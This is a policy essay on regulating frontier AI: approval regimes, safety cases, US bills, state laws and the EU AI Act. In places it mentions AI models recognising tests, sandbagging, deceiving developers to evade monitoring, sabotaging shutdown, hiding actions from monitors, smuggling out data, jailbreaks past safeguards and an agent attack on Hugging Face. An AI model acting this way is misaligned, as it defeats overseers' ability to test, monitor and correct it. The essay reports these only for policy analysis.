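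The comparison with drugs is weaker on what a test can measure. A drug is a fixed substance that patients take for a stated illness, and a large enough trial will reveal its common side effects. A general-purpose model has no set list of uses, and its users can give it new tools or retrain it. Its worst harms would be rare and might fall on people who never used it. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently.

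Aviation regulators expect a manufacturer to show that a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could fly a prototype for that long, so engineers combine the failure rates of individual parts with an analysis of how one failure leads to another. AI developers would also have to use small tests to argue that a catastrophe is rare. But a model's weights are set by training, not designed by engineers as parts that can each be tested.

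Aviation also shows how a regulator can come to depend on the companies it oversees. American officials let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Nuclear power is the best precedent for approving a project in stages. Under the traditional American procedure, a company needs a permit to build a reactor and later a licence to run it. As with AI, an accident could harm people far away who never agreed to the risk. However, a thief can take an entire AI model by copying its weights, which isn't possible with a reactor. Engineers can also use physics to calculate fairly well how a reactor will behave before it is fuelled, but AI developers can't make a comparable calculation before a training run.

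These precedents support the idea of asking permission. They offer less reassurance that a developer could supply the evidence.

### How an approval regime works

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a country with an approval regime. Because the run is above the compute threshold, the developer must apply for approval. A careful law would have other triggers too, such as when a smaller model scores unexpectedly high on a test of dangerous abilities.

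The developer then submits a file describing the model, the uses the developer wants to allow, the test results, the protections against theft and the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer should have to include results that weaken that argument. Since the developer chooses what to measure, the law also needs a penalty for leaving things out.

Independent evaluators repeat the most important tests and add their own. They need more access than a customer gets, including a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, and enough time to use it. Evaluators who rely on the developer for fees or future work have a reason to be lenient. The regulator could avoid this by choosing the evaluators itself and paying them from an industry levy.

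The regulator then decides whether to grant approval, and its decision depends heavily on the standard it applies. It could weigh benefits against risks, as American officials do with medicines, set a numerical limit on risk, as in aviation, or require the developer to do everything reasonably practicable to reduce risk, as British workplace safety law does. A vague standard leaves developers unsure what they must prove and makes it easier for a friendly official to approve anything.

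The law must also settle what happens if the regulator doesn't answer. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless officials objected. Congress changed this in 1962, and officials must now approve a new drug before it can be sold. An understaffed agency would hold up nearly everything under the current rule, whereas the 1938 rule would let nearly all of it through.

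A regulator can attach conditions to its approval. The developer might have to keep the weights on its own servers and check the identity of customers who ask for help with advanced biology. It might also have to monitor how people use the model, report incidents and apply again before making a major change. If new evidence undermined the original case for safety, the regulator could suspend or withdraw its approval. Suspension or withdrawal works while the model runs on the company's servers, but does little once the public has downloaded it.

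If the regulator refuses approval, the developer can appeal to a court. Judges would mostly ask whether the regulator followed the law and gave sensible reasons, since they can't easily repeat the tests. The model should stay off the market during the appeal, or developers could get around the regulator by suing it.

### What each gate would miss

A safety review before training would miss abilities that nobody predicted and could miss improvements made later. Developers can make a finished model more capable with further reinforcement learning, better tools or more computing time for each answer. They can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model may stay below the compute threshold. Regulators could catch some of this by approving a long training run in stages, with tests of the partly trained model at agreed points.

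Requiring proof of safety before internal deployment would catch surprises that appear by the end of training, but it would come too late to prevent accidents during training and testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The law would miss these accidents if it exempted testing, but without an exemption the developer could never run the tests that produce the evidence the regulator wants.

The best answer is probably to regulate the test environment separately, with containment rules that apply as soon as a model can act on a computer. The law would then have to define when testing ends, because a developer could keep a model "under test" for months while its engineers use it every day.

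Requiring proof of safety before external deployment gives the regulator the most evidence, including records of how the model behaved inside the company. But it comes too late to prevent harm before release, and the regulator still can't foresee everything customers will do with the model.

A government could combine all three, with a short review of the training plan, a strict decision before internal use and a lighter check before release. This would take longer than a single check, but reviewers would be more likely to catch errors missed at an earlier stage.

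### A safety case for biological weapons

The developer could give the regulator a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer starts with a main claim, divides it into narrower claims and attaches evidence to each one, so that a critical reader can look for the weakest part of the argument. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

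*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI developer might use. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it are strong enough to stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do great harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned its trust.

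Suppose a developer wants to offer a chatbot from its own servers for the next six months, and its top claim is that the chatbot will not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer first has to define "novice", perhaps as someone with no laboratory training, and "materially", perhaps as adding more than one expected attack every hundred years.

The developer can support the claim by arguing either that the model is unable to give much help or that its safeguards would keep a novice from getting that help. Either argument is enough if every step in it holds.

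| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| *Inability:* the tests cover the steps that stop novices | Biologists map the route to a weapon and choose harmless tasks that resemble its hardest steps | A workable route that nobody tested |
| *Inability:* the model gives little help with those steps | In a controlled trial, novices with the model do about as well as novices with only a search engine | The group with the model does clearly better, or the trial is too small to detect a difference |
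| *Inability:* the tests brought out the model's full ability | Testers removed its refusals, gave it tools and trained it further on biology | A cheap new technique raises its scores, or the model underperformed on purpose |
| *Safeguards:* the system blocks dangerous requests | Expert testers spend weeks trying to get past the safeguards | A jailbreak, meaning a way of wording requests that gets past them |
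| *Safeguards:* staff quickly stop anyone who gets through | Drills with fake suspicious accounts measure how long detection takes | A user who spreads the questions over many accounts |
| *Safeguards:* nobody can run the model without them | Security tests, and a decision not to publish the weights | Theft of the weights, or a retraining service that removes the refusals |

The inability half of the argument, that a model can't cause a given harm, follows a method from Goemans, Buhl and colleagues' *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). Their example starts with the ways a cyberattack might happen, then moves to substitute tasks and test results. The step from the substitute task to the real one is usually the hardest to defend. A model that fails a written biology test almost certainly can't guide a novice through the laboratory work, but one that passes might not be able to either.

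For the safeguards half, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), propose measuring how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards and feeding the result into a model of the risk. A simplified version needs four numbers. *N* is the number of novices who would try each year, *s* is the share that the safeguards stop from getting help, *u* is each novice's chance of success without the model and *v* is the chance with its full help. The expected number of extra attacks each year is then

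*N* × (1 − *s*) × (*v* − *u*)

Suppose that 200 novices try each year, that full help from the chatbot raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and that the safeguards stop 95% of them from getting that help. The result is 0.009 extra attacks a year, or one every 111 years, which just meets the developer's definition. If someone then published a jailbreak and the safeguards stopped only half of the novices, the risk would be ten times higher and the case would fail. The developer would have to repair the safeguards or withdraw the chatbot.

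These numbers are also invented, and a real developer would have trouble replacing some of them. Expert testing can give a rough idea of *s*, but nobody knows how many novices would try or how often they would succeed. The calculation is still useful because the regulator can see which guesses the conclusion depends on.

Test results also cast doubt on the safeguards argument. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found jailbreaks in every system it tested. The expert effort needed to find them differed about fortyfold between two models released six months apart. A regulator might still reasonably accept safeguards that take a skilled team many hours to defeat, if the developer can respond quickly when someone defeats them.

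As models learn more biology, developers will no longer be able to argue that their models lack the ability to cause harm, and will have to argue that safeguards prevent it. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't make that argument either, because users can remove the refusals themselves.

Loss of control needs a different safety case because the model itself might try to get around the safeguards. In *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), Korbak, Clymer and colleagues imagine an AI agent working inside an AI company and argue that it could not smuggle out sensitive data. The evidence comes from testers who build models that try to do this and check whether the company's monitoring stops them. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the AI Security Institute went further in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), outlining how a developer might argue that an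 AI system that does research is honest. Part of their argument is that training AI systems to win debates against each other makes them mostly honest, which researchers have not yet established.

A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe. A regulator should therefore pay someone to argue that the system is unsafe. Producing good enough evidence for the most capable models is a separate and harder problem, and it may not yet be possible.

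### The Sanders-Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and set up an approval regime for advanced AI below that level. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026, but news reports differ on when Sanders introduced it. MeriTalk reported that he did so on the day of the announcement, but his office called the legislation "forthcoming" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. According to The Standard, Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day.

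The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence in those three weeks. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any AI that could match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The 23 September statement, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, raised the threshold to exceeding human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover AI that could disempower humanity.

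According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause on other advanced AI would start immediately. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a system above the bill's compute threshold, or deploy one they had not already released. The pause would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by quickly filling them with people who would write weak rules.

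After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public deployment, as Roll Call reports. The department would also monitor systems throughout their life cycle, and could order a developer to disconnect a dangerous one from the internet or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Between the start of development and final approval, the public would depend mainly on this monitoring to catch dangerous use inside the company.

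The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. This may be its most far-reaching provision. Researchers have already documented current models deceiving users, so a strict reading could outlaw products people use today. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and the department would presumably have to decide how much deception would trigger the ban.

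Some of the penalties are as severe as those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The government could dissolve companies, imprison people who recklessly break certain provisions, and ban some individuals from the AI industry for ten years. It could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". The bill remains in committee.

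### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed a milder measure a year earlier, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which they introduced in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes it as forcing developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing before selling them. That is roughly right, although the bill would not require models to pass the tests.

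Within 90 days of the bill's enactment, the Department of Energy would set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. Testers would try to bypass a model's safeguards with at least the skill expected of real attackers, then report the risks to the developer. Developers could not deploy a covered model without meeting these duties, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million for each day of violation.

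The bill contains no safety standard and gives the department no power to block a release. A developer could cooperate fully, receive an alarming report and release the model the next day. The bill defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the company, so internal use would not trigger the ban. But the duty to provide information applies to anyone who takes steps to begin a training run, so officials could ask about a model long before its release.

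Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that would be certain to grow into active regulation. "Certain" is too strong, but the sponsors clearly intended to go further. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, including licensing requirements. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to nationalisation. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

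This approach would let officials learn how to test models before Congress chose a pass mark, but several more generations of models might come out in the meantime. Because its threshold is higher, the bill would cover far fewer models than the Sanders-Casar bill. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by law. The bill provides no new money.

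Congress has shown little interest. In June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page for the bill, *S. 2938*, listed no action since the bill was introduced and referred to committee on the same day. If Congress doesn't pass this bill and the Sanders-Casar bill before its current term ends in January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI advocated licences in 2023. In September 2026 it asked that developers be required to pass evaluations before deploying a model and to make a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. The second request goes beyond the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would not require developers to justify continuing a run at any point.

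But a safety requirement is only as strict as the conditions for meeting it. A developer that only has to complete an evaluation can release a model that did badly on it, and one whose own executives approve its safety case is still judging itself. To turn OpenAI's requests into an approval regime, Congress would have to prohibit the training run or the release by default, let an outside regulator decide whether to allow it, and state how much risk the developer must rule out.

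The word "continue" also matters because a safety case made partway through a training run can draw on tests of the partly trained model, so it should be better informed than one written beforehand. By then, though, the developer has already spent part of the money. The Sanders-Casar bill would require a plan before development begins.

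## The case for disclosure, audits and limited powers to stop a model

An approval regime needs a regulator that can tell a good safety case from a bad one. Some people who want binding rules doubt that anyone can do this reliably yet. They would start with disclosure, audits and a narrow power to stop a model, which governments could enforce now, and tighten the rules as researchers learned more.

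### Why disclosure might come first

The main reason to delay setting a pass mark is that the tests are immature. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, including evaluations of severe risks, rely on methods that do not yet exist.

Legislators who choose a test too early may also choose the wrong one. If in 2023 Congress had required every frontier model to pass a safety test before release, the test would probably have examined what chatbots said, because they were then the main product. It would have revealed little about the agents that broke into Hugging Face three years later.

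Disclosure helps a regulator write a better test. An official who reads five companies' safety plans can see which has the weakest protections, and incident reports from all five would show which failures are common. A disclosure law can also make promises like those made in Seoul partly enforceable, by requiring a developer to publish a safety plan and fining it for breaking that plan.

The argument for a narrow power to stop models is that officials who wrongly block a model deprive people of something useful, and a vague power would let them punish companies they dislike. The power will be harder to abuse if the law makes officials identify a grave danger, give written reasons and defend those reasons in court.

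Some advocates would not create a power to stop models for now. *Be It Enacted*, an October 2025 essay by a former government official, proposes that developers disclose how they test for severe risks and how they intend their models to behave. Courts would deal with actual harm under existing liability law, and states could not pass certain kinds of AI law for three years.

This case has two weaknesses. The Institute for Security and Technology counts outside audits among the requirements that lack a method. Without a science of AI risk, an auditor can check whether a company kept its promises but can't judge very well whether those promises were good enough. The approach also assumes that warnings will come before a disaster and that legislators will act on them. The incidents of summer 2026 offer mixed evidence. They did limited damage and led to a House bill within two days of OpenAI's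 disclosure, but Congress had passed nothing by early December.

### What three American states require

Most of the later texts follow California's S.B. 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them, and they must publicly justify any significant change to it. They must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

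Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the law gives nobody the power to stop a release, and a loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. Nobody has reported injuries from the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI would have had nothing to report under that clause. Another clause, which covers models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, might have applied.

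New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a tougher version, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act drops this ban and largely copies California's rules. It is stricter than California's in some respects, since developers have only 72 hours to report an incident and repeat violations can cost $3 million. A new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee developers.

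Illinois followed with S.B. 315 in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes it as a frontier model safety bill and places it in an unusually active few weeks that ended with the first major House draft in June.

### What the European Union can do

The EU's AI Act gives regulators more power than California's or New York's law does. Its heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, although models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

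The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can then ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict access to the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can use these powers even when the danger isn't imminent. Europe therefore has something close to a general power to stop a model, even though developers don't need its permission to release one. The Commission can take a model off the European market, but it can't stop an American company from training it or selling it elsewhere.

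### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It has three tiers of duties:

- Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a report on each new model by the time it releases the model. It must report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
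- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Each year it must hire an outside auditor to check that it did.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also hire an independent verification organisation, which is an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department.

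The auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, while the evaluator has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the company's protections are good enough. The two upper tiers depend on revenue as well as spending, so a start-up with no revenue could spend $20 billion on training without having to publish a framework.

The bill defines incidents more broadly than California does. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm. Any loss of control of a frontier model counts, so OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours.

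The evaluator has to decide whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. This test could permit a lot of risk. A model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits could pass with almost a 5% chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster. The bill also doesn't specify how to weigh deaths against money, or whether a company's own profits count as a benefit. Much would depend on the methods that evaluators propose and the department accepts when it licenses them.

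An evaluator must report to the department and the developer at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will correct any problems, and the evaluator then has seven days to say whether the response is adequate. The developer must publish the evaluator's report, but it can black out trade secrets and security details.

Evaluators can lose their licences if models they approved turn out to lack adequate protection. But people harmed by such a model could hold the evaluator liable only by proving that the evaluator's wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. An evaluator that followed the rules would not be liable. Without some immunity, few firms might accept the work, but this much immunity removes a strong reason to be careful.

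The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or release if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". In an emergency, the secretary could issue a provisional order before completing a formal finding or hearing from the company. The company could then demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A provisional order would last at most 45 days.

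To keep a model off the market for longer, the secretary would need a final order with written reasons. It would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding each time. The company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order would stay in force unless the judge decided otherwise. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs.

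One provision conflicts with the promise to tighten the rules as knowledge grows. The department could update the required contents of safety frameworks every year, but it could only raise the compute and revenue thresholds, never lower them. If better algorithms made a model trained with 10^25 FLOP dangerous, officials could not bring it under the act unless Congress passed another law.

### Other federal proposals

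Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it after an incident. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the possible triggers, which include a system that sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its actions from monitors or pursues a goal its developer never intended. Unintended behaviour that caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage would also qualify. Officials could begin with a smaller step, such as reducing a model's computing power or disabling one ability.

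Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in response to the Hugging Face attack, but it might not have covered that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing, and only systems offered to outside customers. The attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

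Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill with a duty of care, a legal obligation to design AI systems with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decision in court. The senators had published no text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power to give the government, so any comparison with their draft is provisional.

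Anthropic circulated its own draft in October. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require safety frameworks, incident reports and assessments by independent evaluators. But Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could suspend a model. This would protect a company from a politically motivated order. It would also delay an emergency suspension, though probably not by much, since American judges can issue temporary orders within hours.

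The SAFE AI Act exists only as an outline, which Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released on 19 November. It would combine safety frameworks and incident reports with emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

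Nine days earlier, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler had introduced the American AI Security Act, which comes closer to an approval regime. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a new model before releasing it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days to evaluate the model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline.

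| Text | Coverage | What developers must show or do | Who judges | Who can stop a model, and on what proof | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; evaluators only for the largest | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk (largest developers) | Licensed evaluators | Commerce secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides state duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
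| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing and earn at least $500 million a year | They can slow or shut down the system | Homeland Security | Homeland security secretary, after a qualifying incident | No override reported |
| Thune-Klobuchar-Cruz draft | Models with the most advanced capabilities | They design models to prevent catastrophic risks | Still in dispute in September | The government, if it judges a model unsafe | Overrides state AI laws |
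| Anthropic draft | Frontier developers | They publish frameworks and model reports, and report incidents | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, on proof of an imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Overrides some state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Frontier developers | They have safety frameworks and report incidents | Government and outside evaluators | The government, on a "serious and immediate danger" | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
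| American AI Security Act | Foundation models that meet criteria set by regulation | They give the NSA access and follow its recommendations | NSA | Release generally waits for the NSA's review, with no need for imminent danger | No override reported |

### A serious danger that is not imminent

What these laws achieve could depend on the word "imminent." Suppose a very large developer's evaluator finds that an unreleased model gives a trained biologist substantial help in designing a dangerous virus. The biologist would still need about a year of laboratory work, and nobody is known to be trying. The evaluator thinks the model could eventually contribute to thousands of deaths and recommends that the developer add safeguards before releasing it. The developer disagrees and wants to release the model next week.

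Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would report its finding, the developer would explain its response, and the evaluator could call that response inadequate. The public would eventually see a redacted report. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting an evaluator's advice, but it tells the department to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which might force the developer to act. It is unclear whether that phrase covers developers or only evaluators, since the evaluators are the ones who hold licences.

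The secretary could instead try to block the release with the emergency power, arguing that a risk can exist today even if the harm is a year away. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The company would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless, since almost any dangerous model would qualify. The secretary could not count on winning, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret ambiguous statutes themselves and not defer to an agency's reading.

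The other proposals are easier to apply. Lieu's bill would not help, because the model has done nothing outside a test. Anthropic's draft requires an imminent danger, so a judge would probably refuse to suspend the model. The SAFE AI outline's emergency authority would probably not apply either, because the danger is not immediate. However, the outline also provides for government tests before deployment, and its final text might let officials act on the results.

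The Senate draft might allow the government to block the release, since reports of it mention no requirement that the danger be imminent. The American AI Security Act would most clearly allow this, because its reviews would cover help with biological weapons and the NSA could make safeguards a condition of release. But the NSA would have to finish its review on time.

Existing state law would not solve the problem. In California the developer could release the model if it followed its own framework and published its risk assessment. New York's original ban on unreasonably risky releases might have covered this case, but the amended act would not. The European Commission could evaluate the model and ask the developer to keep it off the European market until it had better safeguards.

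This case is probably more realistic than one in which officials learn of an attack days before it happens. Most evidence about a new model comes from tests, which can show what the model can do but rarely when someone will use it to cause harm. If the law let officials act only when danger was imminent, many of an evaluator's most useful findings would be only advisory.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

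The US government has already stopped models without any of these statutes, when it used export controls to keep foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Access stopped on 12 June 2026, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access resumed the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

Export-control law lets the government restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, including foreigners inside the United States. If a company can't check its users' citizenship, a rule against foreign users can effectively bar everyone. Congress exempted most decisions under the main export-control statute, passed in 2018, from the ordinary procedures for challenging an agency in court.

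The suspension shows that the US government can act quickly. But export controls, which Congress wrote mainly to keep technology from foreign rivals, are a poor substitute for a safety law. The government can impose them without an evaluator's finding or a public explanation of what the company must fix. They also do little about dangers from American users or from a model that its developer runs only with American staff.

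A dedicated law might not have prevented the suspension, which lasted about 18 days. The FRONTIER Act allows provisional orders of up to 45 days, and courts could not normally review such an order before it became final. But the act would have required the commerce secretary to identify an imminent catastrophic risk, tell Congress within three days and offer the company a hearing.

The bill also makes its emergency procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could go to court to block any other action taken on that ground. A president could try to avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as preventing a foreign government from using the model. Anthropic's draft seems to close this gap, since it would bar any other agency or officer from suspending a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest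 in that provision, but any company that a future administration disliked would also benefit from it.

### When federal law overrides state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can choose how much room to leave the states. It can set minimum requirements that states may exceed, as it does with wages, or forbid states to add to its requirements. If a statute doesn't say whether states may add to it, courts may still strike down a state law that conflicts with it. A president can't override state laws by executive order alone, so Trump's task force against state AI laws has to find a conflict with the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

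Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, states could not "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. The word "enforce" suggests that the bill would override laws already in force, such as S.B. 53. But a court might decide that "new" protects older laws, or that it allows states to repeat the federal duties and enforce them as well.

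Under the bill, states could still protect children from AI systems, regulate how people use AI and apply general laws that don't single out AI developers. They might also be able to prohibit the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, as New York's legislature first tried to do, because a simple ban is not a rule on disclosure, audits or incident reports. The bill would block a state licensing system, because it counts outside approval of a model as part of auditing.

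A Utah bill that failed in 2026 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the FRONTIER Act's ceiling on state law would prevent states from adopting the core of that bill, though a separate exception would preserve its protections for children.

Opinions on overriding state law depend partly on how good the federal replacement is. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a legal researcher says the Great American AI Act, the FRONTIER Act's predecessor, was the best federal framework proposed up to that point. He still thinks it would do more harm than good as written, because it would override so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act is narrower. On 19 November, Trahan proposed changing it to a federal minimum that would override only weaker state laws, but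 she had not published new bill text by late November.

A floor would avoid much of the damage, but courts would have to decide which laws are weaker. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is clearly weaker than the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours. New York's $3 million penalty for a repeat violation is harder to compare with a federal penalty of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. The drafters could reduce such disputes by letting companies comply with both laws whenever possible.

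### Whether companies would set their own standards

The most common objection to disclosure laws is that they let companies decide how safe their models need to be. When she released the SAFE AI outline, Jacobs complained that "the companies write their own rules". Under California's law, a developer chooses its own risk thresholds, tests and response to a bad result. The law may also discourage companies from committing to strict safeguards, because they risk a penalty if they fall short and can largely avoid that risk by committing to very little.

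Supporters can reply that publication puts pressure on companies with weak safety frameworks. Investors and customers can compare those companies with competitors, and a judge in a negligence case can ask why a company did less than the rest of the industry. A developer that wants to weaken its framework has to explain the change in public. This is better than a voluntary promise, but the pressure depends on how much interest the public takes in long technical documents.

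The FRONTIER Act is a better answer because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for every framework and a licensed evaluator would judge whether the company's protections were adequate. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, calls the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far and praises its auditing provisions.

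But companies would still choose their own evaluators, and a similar arrangement failed badly in accounting. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and after Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a regulator to oversee auditors. The FRONTIER Act is meant to avoid the same problem by requiring evaluators to be independent of the AI industry and having Congress's own auditors check each year whether they are.

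Even an honest evaluator would have little power over a company that ignored its advice. Congress could fix this by requiring a company to delay a release whenever an evaluator found a serious danger, until the company corrected it or won an appeal. This would be much closer to an approval regime, but developers could still release a model if nobody had found a serious danger in it.

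## The case against binding limits

Opponents of binding limits disagree about how dangerous AI is. Some think warnings of catastrophe are overblown. Others take the warnings seriously but expect a halt or a licensing system to make matters worse, and several of them would accept milder rules.

### The Trump administration's refusal to slow the industry

President Trump promised on 29 September 2026 that he would "never stifle the growth" of a technology he considers bigger than the Industrial Revolution, according to Mint's *Trump’s AI game plan*. He said that "there should be tremendous self-regulation" and that the Justice Department and the FBI already provide regulation. A week earlier, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme'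 in UN address*. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

Trump's main reason is that restrictions could cost the United States its lead over China, a claim that depends on what China would do. He also told the UN that the people who warn about AI are the same people who warned about global warming, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. This is a poor argument, because old climate forecasts don't show whether a developer controls its models, and some of the most prominent warnings come from people who build AI. One of them, Dario Amodei, published a call for slower development 17 days before he signed Trump's accord with AI companies.

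The administration is less opposed to intervention than these speeches suggest. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wants the United States to keep the ability to step in if AI causes trouble, and in June the government blocked foreigners from using two Anthropic models. The administration seems to object less to stopping a model than to standing rules that would limit its own discretion as well as the companies'.

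### AI as a normal technology

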